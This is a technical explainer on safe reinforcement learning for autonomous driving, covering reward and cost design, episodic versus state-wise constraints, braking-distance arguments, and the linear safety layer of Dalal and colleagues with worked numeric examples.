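# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: safety layers, action projection and state-wise constraints

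## How a driving policy learns from reward and cost

Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving is the study of how to train a driving program by trial and error while limiting harm. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a program to maximize a numerical reward. For a car, the reward mostly measures progress along a route, and maximizing it does not rule out collisions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which marks dangerous moments, and trains the program to collect a high reward while keeping the cost under a limit. Most of this work happens in simulators because public safety concerns make it hard to train or test such programs on real roads at any scale.

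### The car, its reward and its critic

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving simulator of the same name, in which a program controls a car in traffic. At every time step the program receives a list of numbers, called the state. Of these, 240 are lidar readings, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, out to 50 metres. Others give the car's steering, heading, speed and distance from the edges of the road, and the rest give the position of the next checkpoints on the route, which are about 50 metres apart. (Strictly, this is an observation and not the full state, because it omits a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, for example. Most of the papers ignore the difference.) The program then outputs an action, which consists of a steering value and a throttle or brake value.

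The policy, or actor, is the function that maps states to actions, here a neural network. After each action, the simulator advances one step and returns a new state and a reward. In MetaDrive, the reward for an ordinary step is the distance gained along the lane plus 0.1 times the car's speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. The reward for the last step of a trip is +10 if the car arrives and −5 if it crashes or leaves the road. Li and colleagues found that the distance term was the most important part of the reward.

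The policy should maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually 0.99 in this work, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. A Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, consists of the states, actions, rewards, discount factor, starting conditions and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

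The reward of a single step is a poor guide to driving, because accelerating into a closing gap earns a high reward now but ends badly two seconds later. Actor-critic methods therefore train another network, the critic. Its output, Q(s, a), estimates the return if the car takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The critic is trained to satisfy the Bellman equation, which requires the value of an action to equal its reward plus γ times the value of the next state and action. Training computes both quantities for a recorded step and moves the first towards the second. It then uses the critic to improve the actor, which is the policy. If Q would rise with slightly more left steering in some state, training shifts the policy's weights so that it steers slightly more to the left there.

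An on-policy algorithm learns only from steps that the current policy has just produced, and discards them after the update. An off-policy algorithm keeps every step (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it, so it can learn many times from one near miss. It can also learn from old driving logs or from human drivers. When Li and colleagues trained both kinds for 500,000 steps, with collisions penalised in the reward, the off-policy algorithm SAC completed 80 per cent of test trips and the on-policy algorithm PPO 21 per cent. So few steps favour the algorithm that learns more from each one, and the result doesn't show how well PPO would drive after ten times as many. But driving projects are short of steps. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a toolkit for comparing safe driving methods, needed one million steps for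 the MetaDrive task, whereas an earlier on-policy benchmark used ten million even for toy problems.

All the methods in SafeRL-Kit share one off-policy backbone, TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient), which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. In its predecessor, DDPG, the actor learns to choose actions that a single critic rates highly, including those it overrates, and the Bellman update then passes the error back to earlier states. TD3 trains two critics and builds the learning target from the lower of their two estimates. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors have time to shrink. It also adds a little random noise to the next action inside the target, which gives neighbouring actions similar values and removes narrow false peaks in the critics'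 estimates. The targets come from slow-moving copies of the networks, which shift 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current networks each time the copies are updated. Without the paired critics, the average score of a simulated four-legged walker fell from 4,185 to 850, while that of a simulated runner hardly changed, so their importance depends on the task. *HypEMBER* (2026) still builds on TD3, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no rival has consistently beaten it.

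### Adding a cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a limit on each. A policy is feasible if it respects every limit, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a search among policies whose expected costs C₁, C₂, … stay below the bounds b₁, b₂, …. The limit may apply to a whole trip or to every state.

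For the driving task, Zhang and colleagues use a cost of 1 if the car collides or leaves the road on that step, and 0 otherwise. This cost needs no tuning and carries over from one task to another. Some researchers use a more forward-looking cost, such as the distance to the edge of the road. Zhang and colleagues left such designs out of SafeRL-Kit because they depend on knowledge of the particular task.

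This simple cost signal is 0 both when the car misses a lorry by five centimetres and when the road is empty, and 1 for both a scraped barrier and a head-on crash. Because it stays at 0 until a collision happens, a safety critic, Q_c, must predict the danger. It estimates the discounted sum of future cost in the way the ordinary critic estimates future reward. If a collision lasting one step is certain to occur in 20 steps' time, the cost signal is still 0, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a correct safety critic already outputs 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

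An actor that moves towards actions with low predicted cost will tend to find those whose danger the safety critic underestimates. This is the reverse of the reward overestimation that TD3 corrects. Taking the lower of two estimates is cautious for reward, but it would make the underestimation of cost worse.

### Why a collision penalty is hard to set

A more obvious way to use the cost is to subtract it from the reward. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the car to maximise r′ = r − σc, where c is the cost signal and σ is a weight that the designer picks. Most driving research does this. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual collision penalty as a number that designers set by hand, sometimes scaled by the speed at impact, and finds no safety standard that specifies its value. The same practice is common in lane keeping,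 where *CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems as adding up several objectives with fixed weights.

In a made-up example, a car earns 1 point per metre, with no discounting, and trips continue after a collision, as they do in MetaDrive's safe-driving task. Early in training, the car covers 60 metres and spends 30 steps in contact with something. With σ = 1 it nets 30 points, which is better than the zero it would earn by standing still. With σ = 5 it nets −90, so its best option at this stage is to park. Its replay buffer then fills with records of standing still, and it never learns to drive with few enough collisions to earn a positive total.

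The weight σ = 5, which stopped the untrained car from driving, is too small for a car that has learned to drive. If the trained car covers 300 metres with 3 unsafe steps, the penalty is 15 points, a twentieth of its reward. It will still accept contact wherever avoiding it would lose more than 5 metres per unsafe step.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that whether a given penalty deters crashes without deterring driving depends on how good the current policy is, and that the weight would generally have to grow as the policy improves. The paper also calculates, for several published reward functions, how many kilometres a car must average per collision for driving to score higher than staying still. A low figure is a bad sign because the reward then favours driving even for a car that crashes constantly. Human drivers, included for comparison, are at the high end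 of the scale, and the paper gives a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compares fixed penalties with constraints using the example of a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. This is easier to specify because people can argue sensibly about a collision rate, but few could say how many metres of progress should offset a collision.

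Experiments support the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker than the argument. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, vary σ to demonstrate the trade-off, but they use a pole balanced on a cart rather than a car. In MetaDrive, Li and colleagues compared SAC trained on a penalised reward with SAC under a constraint whose penalty weight is adjusted automatically. The constraint cut the average cost per trip from 3.38 to 1.90 with almost no loss of reward, but completed trips fell from 80 to 71 per cent and the cost remained above the experiment's limit of 1. A good fixed weight may still exist, but it is hard to find because the search must be repeated for each task and the right value shifts during training.

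### Safe once trained, or safe throughout

A policy can be safe by the end of training even if it was unsafe during training. Zhang and colleagues aim only for a safe final policy, and accept that their methods will encounter cost signals while learning. Their lowest cost rate over training on the driving task (unsafe steps divided by all steps) was about 1 per cent, or some 10,000 unsafe steps per million. Those steps are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a road. OpenAI said it hoped for a car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

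The danger also varies during training. When Li and colleagues trained SAC on the penalised reward, the cost per trip peaked while the policy was improving fastest.

A policy can avoid accidents during training by learning from recordings instead of driving. Li and colleagues tried this with 36,000 recorded steps from human drivers who completed 97 per cent of their trips. A network that copied the humans' actions completed 1 per cent of its own trips, and an off-policy learner restricted to the recordings completed 11 per cent. In earlier work by the same group, the off-policy learner reached 72 per cent with 300,000 steps from an expert program. The copying network also had the lowest cost in the comparison, 1.00 per trip, presumably because it rarely drove far enough to hit much. A low cost therefore can't be interpreted without the completion rate.

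The other way is to predict what an action will do before taking it. A model-based method does this with a model of the next state, which is either given or learned. A model-free method, such as TD3, learns values and actions from experience alone. Gu and colleagues say that model-based methods learn more efficiently, but accurate models are hard to build. According to Zhang and colleagues, methods that allow no violations during training rely on known dynamics or on a carefully designed energy function, a hand-built measure of how close the system is to danger. A learned model gives a weaker safety guarantee. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which learns its model from experience, reached its destination on every MetaDrive trip, compared with 72 per cent for PPO with a penalised reward, and cut the cost per trip from 14.1 to 2.2. This is a large improvement, but the cost did not reach zero, and the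 same single road was used for training and testing.

Zhang and colleagues sort model-free methods that aim at a safe final policy into three families. Correction methods add a step after the policy that replaces an action predicted to be unsafe with a nearby one predicted to be safe. Recovery methods train a separate policy solely to reduce danger, and switch to it whenever the predicted risk of the main policy's action passes a threshold. Constrained training builds the safety limit into the training objective, so that the policy's own output should already respect it.

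## Stating safety as a limit at every state

Correction, recovery and constrained training all need a limit to enforce, and "avoid collisions" is too vague. The driving that a limit permits varies greatly depending on whether it applies to the total cost of a trip, the cost of each step, or the cost that each step is likely to lead to.

### Episodic, instantaneous and state-wise constraints

Let c_t be the cost signal at step t, and let E stand for the average over everything that chance affects, such as the behaviour of other traffic. An episodic constraint limits the expected total cost of a trip, with later costs counting for less:

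J_C = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

An instantaneous constraint limits the expected cost of each step, given the state in which the car takes it:

E[c_t | s_t] ≤ ε, for every t

A state-wise constraint, as Zhang and colleagues define it, limits the predicted future cost at every state that the car visits:

Q_c(s_t, a_t) ≤ δ, for every t

Here Q_c(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of c_t + γc_{t+1} + γ²c_{t+2} + …, the quantity that the safety critic estimates.

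The episodic and state-wise formulas contain the same discounted sum. J_C is the average of Q_c over the states in which trips begin, so an episodic constraint limits Q_c once, at the start. Discounting then hides late collisions. If a policy crashes 500 steps into every trip, the crash adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to J_C, and the policy easily meets an episodic limit of 0.1. It breaks a state-wise limit of 0.1 once the car is within 229 steps of the crash. (Some versions of the episodic constraint leave out the discount, which closes this loophole.)

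An instantaneous constraint implies an episodic one. If no step has an expected cost above ε, the discounted total cannot exceed ε/(1−γ), so with γ = 0.99 a limit of 0.01 per step keeps the total at or below 1. The reverse does not hold, because a trip can stay within the total limit while incurring all of its cost in one place. Zhang and colleagues consider episodic constraints suitable for quantities such as energy consumption, where only the total matters, and instantaneous ones essential for avoiding accidents.

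Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, define a stricter problem, the state-wise constrained Markov decision process. It is a CMDP in which every cost function C_i must satisfy

C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ≤ w_i

on every transition that the policy produces. The definition contains no average, so a single violation makes a policy infeasible. With a binary cost and w = 0, it simply means that the car never collides. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the same name for a milder problem, in which only the expected cost of each transition must stay below w_i. "State-wise" therefore has at least three meanings in this literature. Without further qualification it has Zhang and colleagues' meaning here, since SafeRL-Kit uses that one.

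Whether a safety limit applies to the average or to every case matters as much as the number of steps it covers. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort seven common formulations by this difference. Formulations whose limits must hold with probability 1 usually give safer policies that earn less reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If expected damage is limited to 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5, but about one episode in six ends with 10 or more. If the limit must always hold, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times.

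A designer may instead want to limit the chance of entering any unsafe state during a trip to α. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to do this with a cumulative constraint. For a trip of T+1 steps, each unsafe state adds 1 − α/(T+1) to a total, each safe state subtracts α/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed 0. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps to at most α, and the chance of having at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number. The constraint is stricter than necessary because it counts every unsafe step. If one trip in 1,000 includes a collision and the contact lasts 50 steps, the chance of an accident is 0.001 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05.

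### Why a one-step limit comes too late for a fast car

Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. It can brake at 8 m/s² and chooses a new action every tenth of a second, so it covers 3 metres between choices. Its braking distance is v²/2a = 900/16, or about 56 metres.

An instantaneous constraint with a binary cost blocks only actions that cause a collision on the next step. It allows full throttle at a gap of 56 metres, and even at 10 metres, because the car will still be 7 metres from the lorry when it next chooses an action. The constraint first blocks an action at a gap of about 3 metres, and from there the car hits the lorry at 105 km/h even with full braking. By then, the collision has been unavoidable for roughly 18 steps, during which every action satisfied the constraint.

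| Speed | Braking distance | Distance per step | Steps on which a crash is certain but every action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 1.6 m | 0.5 m | 2 |
| 54 km/h | 14 m | 1.5 m | 8 |
| 108 km/h | 56 m | 3 m | 18 |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance travelled per time step grows only linearly. A one-step limit may therefore be enough for a slow delivery robot, but not for a car on a motorway.

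Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same failure for a car following another, where the only constraint is to keep a positive gap at the next step. They call a state initially feasible if some policy can satisfy the constraint from there, and endlessly feasible if satisfying it now can never lead to a state where no policy can satisfy it. The state of the car 10 metres from the lorry is only initially feasible. Planning a few steps further ahead may not prevent the failure. In their simulated emergency-braking task, a controller that planned five steps ahead delayed braking until, by the fourth step, it could no longer prevent a violation.

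One remedy is to include the braking distance in the constraint by requiring a gap of at least v²/2a at every step. A one-step check then works, because a car that meets the constraint can keep meeting it by braking fully. Control barrier functions generalise this idea, but they require a model of the car. A model-free method uses Q_c instead.

### Choosing the limit on predicted cost

In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the best action in a feasible state is the one with the highest Q among those with Q_c ≤ δ. According to their Proposition 1, if δ ≤ ε·γ^T, any policy that satisfies Q_c ≤ δ at every visited state keeps the expected cost of each step within the planning span T at or below ε.

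The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, from the current state, the expected cost k steps ahead is greater than ε, for some k smaller than T. Costs are never negative, so the other terms of the sum cannot cancel this one, and

Q_c ≥ γ^k · E[c_{t+k}] > γ^k · ε > γ^T · ε ≥ δ

This contradicts Q_c ≤ δ.

Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1 in all their tasks. With a binary cost, a step's expected cost is the probability that the step is unsafe, so under the limit this probability can be at most 0.1/0.99^k for the step k steps ahead.

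| Steps ahead | Highest probability of an unsafe step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 229 | 1.00 |

A collision that is certain to happen therefore breaks the limit if it is up to 229 steps ahead, which is 23 seconds at ten steps per second. Zhang and colleagues say that δ = 0.1 gives a safe planning span of at least 100 steps. This is correct, but over 100 steps the proposition only excludes an expected cost above 0.27 per step.

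A long span T doesn't necessarily make the car too cautious. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a racing car that can slow down and avoid an obstacle from 20 steps away. Setting T above 20 doesn't change its best sequence of actions, because it gains nothing by reacting earlier. This assumes that Q_c is correct, but a learned estimate is limited by its input. MetaDrive's lidar reaches 50 metres, which is less than the braking distance from 108 km/h. A safety critic with that input can learn that driving so fast is generally risky, but it cannot detect the lorry in time for the car to stop.

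### What the limit still allows

If every step has the same probability p of being unsafe, then

Q_c = p + γp + γ²p + … = p/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99, Q_c is 100 times p, so δ = 0.1 permits one unsafe step in 1,000, or one every 100 seconds at ten steps per second. A car could satisfy this constraint while scraping a barrier that often, which would be unacceptable on any road.

If a policy keeps Q_c ≤ δ everywhere, its long-run cost rate p is at most δ(1−γ), because the average of Q_c over a long drive is p/(1−γ) even when the danger varies from place to place. A policy can reach this maximum only if collisions come without warning. If a collision is already certain in the state just before it, Q_c is about 1 in that state, which breaks the limit. Taken literally, the constraint therefore allows some collisions caused by a burst tyre but none with a lorry that was in view for three seconds. In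 practice, the car has only a network's estimate of Q_c, which can be too low even when the lorry is in view.

A designer who wants at most one unsafe step in a million needs δ = 0.0001. The safety critic would then have to distinguish 0.0001 from 0.0002 reliably, which is hard for a network trained on zeros and ones.

### Experiments with the limit at or near zero

Setting the episodic limit d to 0 is the obvious way to require that a car never collide. Zhang and colleagues tested three on-policy methods with this limit on their Stabilization task, in which a cart earns reward for keeping a pole upright and incurs a cost of 1 when the pole leans too far or swings too fast. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep each policy update within the cost limit, while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian adjust a penalty weight according to how far the cost is from the limit. All three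 failed to improve the policy and still incurred costs. The unrolling safety layer (USL), which trains with a penalty on Q_c and then corrects each action, learned a reasonable policy and ended with zero cost.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the length of the trips. A limit on total cost over thousands of steps is easy to break, and the total gives little indication of which action broke it. The two Lagrangian methods also have a problem with their penalty weight, which changes in proportion to J_C − d. Since costs are never negative, this difference can't be negative when d = 0, so the weight can rise but never fall.

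But the comparison doesn't isolate the form of the constraint. USL had a limit of 0.1 on a different quantity, learned off-policy and corrected its actions while running, and any of these differences could explain part of its advantage. Zhao, Chen and colleagues ran a more even test, in which simulated robots had to reach a goal without touching hazards. Every safe method had a cost limit of 0 and built on the same on-policy algorithm, TRPO. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian again failed to get close to zero cost. So did the TRPO version of USL, which they attribute to errors in its safety critic. Only their own method, which constrains the maximum cost along a trajectory, came close to zero. Like Zhang and colleagues, they have an interest in their own method doing well. Still, the test is good evidence that a limit on predicted cost doesn't produce a safe policy when the prediction is poor.

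Zhang and colleagues also ran USL on Stabilization with values of δ from 0.1 to 1. The learning curves changed little, and they conclude that the method is robust to the choice of δ. At δ = 1, however, the final policy no longer reached zero cost, because an action that is certain to cause a single violation on the next step has Q_c = 1, which the limit allows. The pole in Stabilization can be steadied within a few steps, but a fast car has to react much earlier, so the robustness may not carry over to driving.

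### Binary and graded costs

A binary cost makes limits much easier to set than a graded cost does, because δ = 0.1 means the same thing in every task. Suppose a graded cost rises from 0 at one metre from the road edge to 1 at the edge. A car that drives steadily at 0.9 metres from the edge incurs 0.1 on every step and never leaves the road, yet its Q_c is 0.1/(1−0.99) = 10, a hundred times the limit. The designer must choose a new δ, and in effect decide how many steps near the edge are as bad as leaving the road. This brings back some of the difficulty of choosing a collision penalty.

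Distance alone is also a rough measure of danger. A car 3 metres from the edge is safe when driving parallel to it, but would cross it in 0.15 seconds if heading straight for it at 20 metres per second. A cost that also accounts for speed and heading is close to the hand-built energy functions that Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A graded cost is useful because it gives information before anything has gone wrong. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, bases the cost on closeness to other vehicles because collisions are rare in short simulations, whereas near misses happen often enough to show whether safety has changed. A graded cost can also keep the guarantees of a binary one. If it is at least as high as the binary cost in every state, a limit on its total also limits the binary total. *Towards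 Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses such a cost to push the system away from the boundary of the safe set. The drawback is that the car drives somewhat more cautiously.

### States with no safe action

Ten metres from the lorry, every action has a Q_c far above 0.1, so the constrained problem has no solution. The car must still act, but Zhang and colleagues define the best action only for feasible states.

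In a doomed state, a binary cost makes Q_c a weak guide for choosing an action. If the car is 40 metres from the lorry and doesn't brake, it hits the lorry after about 13 steps at 108 km/h. If it brakes fully, it hits the lorry after about 17 steps at 58 km/h. If the collision counts as one unsafe step, braking lowers Q_c only from 0.88 to 0.84, and it does so because the impact is later, not because it is slower. A cost that depends on impact speed would favour braking much more strongly.

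Some states are infeasible only because the policy is bad. Q_c depends on what the current policy would do next, so a policy that hasn't learned to brake gives a high Q_c even 100 metres from the lorry. In Yang and colleagues' braking task, the policy drove into states where a violation was inevitable after 50 training steps. After 10,000, it stayed within the constraint throughout and could drive safely from a larger region. A high count of infeasible states early in training therefore partly reflects a poor policy.

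### Turning a trip's budget into limits per state

A cost budget for a whole episode is easy to state but harder to enforce while driving than a limit on each step. Tomashevskiy proposes computing the step limit from the budget. If R is the remaining budget and n the number of steps left, the limit for the next action is about R/n, and a second factor lowers it in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the policy chooses an action whose cost exceeds this limit, a program called a shield replaces it with a fallback action.

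The even split is stricter than the budget requires. Wachi and colleagues prove that a cumulative limit on non-negative costs is equivalent to a set of per-step limits in which each step may use everything that remains. The even split also behaves differently from Tomashevskiy's description, in which the shield tightens as cost accumulates. If a budget of R remains for n steps, an action that passes has a cost of at most R/n, which leaves at least R − R/n for the other n − 1 steps, or at least R/n per step. The budget part of the threshold therefore never falls as long as every action stays within the threshold. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, it starts at 0.1 and rises to 1 if the car incurs no cost for 90 steps. The car may then take ten times as much risk per step as at the start, although the road is no safer. The threshold can tighten only because of the traffic factor or after steps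 on which the fallback action itself exceeded it.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks with a policy trained by DQN, an algorithm that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Tomashevskiy compared the shielded policy only with the same policy unshielded, so the experiment doesn't show whether the budget calculation is better than a fixed threshold. The results for the merging task also appear to contain errors. The unshielded policy's collision rates in two traffic conditions are 0.1231 ± 0.046 and 0.1992 ± 0.049, and its minimum distances are 12.31 ± 0.046 and 19.92 ± 0.049. Separate measurements are unlikely to have the same digits and the same standard deviations, so the size of the improvement on that task is uncertain.

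The guarantee also assumes that every state has an acceptable fallback action, but the car 10 metres from the lorry has none. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this by making the remaining budget part of the state. Its method estimates in advance whether the budget is enough to finish safely from each state, and removes actions that lead to states where it isn't. With a budget of 0 and accurate estimates, it would rule out full throttle before the gap to the lorry shrank to 56 metres.

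## Correcting one action at a time with a linear safety layer

The simplest correction method leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts its actions one at a time. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) place a small calculation, the safety layer, between the policy and the machine. The layer predicts how the proposed action will change a measured quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, over the next time step. If the predicted value breaks a limit, the layer substitutes the closest action predicted to respect it. Dalal and colleagues had cooling plants, robots and vehicles in mind, and they aimed to prevent violations throughout training, not just in the final policy.

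The limits apply to safety signals, which are physical quantities that sensors can read in every state. Let c̄(s) be the signal in state s and C the highest value allowed. Because C is an upper limit, a minimum distance has to be expressed with negative numbers. A gap of 6 metres gives a signal of −6, and a rule that the gap must be at least 5 metres becomes C = −5.

### From logged steps to a corrected action

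Dalal and colleagues first collected data by placing a simulated object at a random position and giving it uniformly random actions until time ran out or the object broke a limit. They recorded 1,000 such episodes per task. The method needs only states, actions and next states, so logs from human operators or old control software would also work, even if nobody can write down how those operators chose their actions.

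The next step is to fit a model to these records:

c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + g(s)ᵀa

Here s′ is the next state and g(s) is a list of numbers, one for each part of the action. The product g(s)ᵀa multiplies each part of the action by its number and adds the results. For a car, g(s) gives how much the signal rises per unit of steering and per unit of throttle. A neural network computes g(s) from the state, so these numbers can vary in complicated ways with speed and position. Within a given state, though, doubling the action doubles its effect on the signal. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded signals. Each limit has its own network, and a single hidden layer of ten neurons was enough in all the test tasks.

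When Dalal and colleagues held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at every step, the model predicted the signal more accurately but the safety layer performed worse. They conclude that varied data matters more than low prediction error, so a developer can't approve a layer based on prediction error alone.

With the model in place, the layer solves a quadratic program at every step. This is an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear limits. If μ(s) is the policy's proposed action, the problem is to

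minimise ½‖a − μ(s)‖² subject to c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀa ≤ Cᵢ for every limit i

The machine carries out the solution, a*. Dalal and colleagues trained their policies with DDPG, but the layer works with any algorithm that outputs continuous actions.

### Deriving the closed form

A general solver for quadratic programs finds the solution by repeated approximation, which is slow if done at every step. Dalal and colleagues avoid using one by assuming that a feasible action exists and that at most one limit is active, meaning that it keeps the solution from equalling the proposed action.

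The derivation uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which identify the solution of a problem of this kind. Give each limit a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and write the Lagrangian:

L = ½‖a − μ‖² + Σ λᵢ(c̄ᵢ + gᵢᵀa − Cᵢ)

At the solution, the derivative of L with respect to a is zero, which gives

a* = μ − Σ λᵢgᵢ

The conditions also require λᵢ(c̄ᵢ + gᵢᵀa* − Cᵢ) = 0, so a multiplier can be positive only if its limit holds with equality. If no limit is active, a* = μ and the layer changes nothing. If one is active, then a* = μ − λg, and substituting this into c̄ + gᵀa* = C gives

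λ = (gᵀμ + c̄ − C) / gᵀg

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would break the limit. If it is negative, the formula sets λ to 0. For a car with steering and throttle, the limit is a straight line that divides the plane of possible actions, and the formula, which takes three lines of code, moves an unsafe action at right angles onto that line.

If there are several limits, Dalal and colleagues calculate λ for each and correct only for the limit with the largest λ. This can pick the wrong limit even when only one is active at the solution, because λ depends on the units. A distance in kilometres has a λ 1,000 times as large as the same distance in metres, although the correction λg is identical. A slight breach measured in kilometres can therefore be chosen over a serious one measured in metres. The error in their proof is the assumption that the proposed action already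 satisfied every limit that the corrected action satisfies. Choosing the limit with the longest correction, λ‖g‖, solves the problem. The mistake probably made no difference in their experiments, where the signals were all distances to similar walls.

### A worked example behind another car

Suppose a car is 6 metres behind another, both travelling at the same speed, and the gap must stay at least 5 metres. Steering and throttle both range from −1 to 1, where negative throttle means braking, and each step lasts one second. In this state g = (0.3, 1.6), so full throttle shortens the gap by 1.6 metres and full right steering shortens it by 0.3 metres. The policy proposes (0, 1.0), which is full throttle straight ahead.

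The predicted signal is −6 + 1.6 = −4.4. The gap would be 4.4 metres, 0.6 metres too short, so

λ = (1.6 − 6 + 5) / (0.3² + 1.6²) = 0.6 / 2.65 ≈ 0.226

a* = (0, 1.0) − 0.226 × (0.3, 1.6) ≈ (−0.07, 0.64)

The car still accelerates, but less, and the predicted gap is exactly 5 metres.

The safety layer also steers slightly to the left, because the objective penalizes a unit of steering no more than a unit of throttle. Without steering, the throttle would have to be 0.625 instead of 0.638, a difference most engineers would probably consider too small to justify turning the wheel. A weighted distance that penalizes steering more would reduce the effect, and the solution would still have a closed form.

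Now suppose that the gap is only 3 metres. Then

λ = (1.6 − 3 + 5) / 2.65 ≈ 1.36

a* ≈ (−0.41, −1.17)

The throttle value is outside the allowed range, and clipping it to −1 gives a predicted gap of 4.72 metres. Even full braking with full left steering gives only 4.9 metres, so no allowed action meets the limit.

Cutting off the braking value at the end of its range can also miss a solution that exists. At a gap of 3.15 metres, the formula gives (−0.39, −1.08). Changing only the braking value to −1 leaves a gap of 4.87 metres, but the action (−0.84, −1) would have restored the full 5 metres. Two limits are active at this solution because the braking range is also a limit, and the quadratic program of Dalal and colleagues doesn't include that range.

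### The original experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, a ball chases a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. The ball must stay on a line segment in Ball-1D and inside a cube with sides of length 1 in Ball-3D. The policy sets the ball's velocity directly. In Spaceship-Corridor and Spaceship-Arena, a spaceship must reach a fixed target without touching the walls. Here the policy controls the thrust, so the ship has inertia. A violation ended the episode in every task.

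They compared the layer with plain DDPG and with DDPG plus a penalty for coming near the boundary. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten runs each, and kept the best width for each task. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

No evaluation episode ended in a violation with the safety layer in any of the ten runs of any task, whereas a significant share did without it, whatever the width of the penalised zone. No single width was best across the tasks, and the results showed no trend that would help a designer choose one.

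The layer also made learning faster. In the two spaceship tasks, it was the only method that learned to reach the target. The ship earned 1,000 points on arrival and nothing before that, and crashes usually ended the episode too early for the other methods to discover the reward. Adding the penalty made their results worse.

These zeros come from favourable conditions. They exclude the 1,000 episodes of random actions, some of which presumably ended in violations. In a real plant, Dalal and colleagues would set the limit below the dangerous value and switch to a cautious backup controller when the limit is reached. The regions were also small and closed, with fixed walls, so random actions could explore them well. For a car in traffic, violations during random driving would matter, and the environment is large, open and full of moving obstacles.

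### Errors in the linear model

Zhang and colleagues found the layer comparatively ineffective in SafeRL-Kit and gave the error of the linear approximation as one of two explanations. Zhao and colleagues go further in their survey, saying that the closed form requires linearised dynamics and a set of safe actions with a straight boundary, and that most real systems have neither. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, constraint violation under the layer rose significantly with the Ant, a legged robot with highly nonlinear motion. Agents using the layer failed to learn safe policies in most of the benchmark's tasks, though their performance was satisfactory in the Defense task.

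A more basic problem for a car is that the formula predicts no change in the signal when a = 0, whatever g(s) is. This is right for the ball, whose action is its velocity, but a car keeps rolling. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3 metres in each 0.1-second step even without any throttle. More training doesn't help. If the random actions are spread evenly around zero, the best-fitting g(s) contains only the effect of the action and leaves out the 3 metres. The spaceship has the same problem, but the distance kept from the walls was evidently enough to make up for the error. A designer can fix the formula by training the network to output one more number, b(s), for the change at zero action. The closed form stays the same, with c̄ + b in place of c̄.

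Dalal and colleagues defend linear models as accurate and well accepted in many fields, such as aircraft design. They also rely on the signals being smooth. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so the approximation improves as the steps get shorter. They had first tried an ordinary network that takes the state and action as input, using gradient descent to find a safe action. This worked, but it was slow, needed carefully chosen step sizes and a tuned weight for each limit, and could miss the best solution.

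A developer can detect these errors in the driving log. After a correction, the model predicts a signal of exactly C, so any difference between C and the next measurement is an error. If the difference grows with the size of the correction, the response to the action is probably curved. If it grows with speed, the formula probably lacks b(s).

### Looking only one step ahead

Zhang and colleagues' other explanation is that a one-step correction accounts for only the next step. Even a perfect model of that step doesn't help once a collision is unavoidable.

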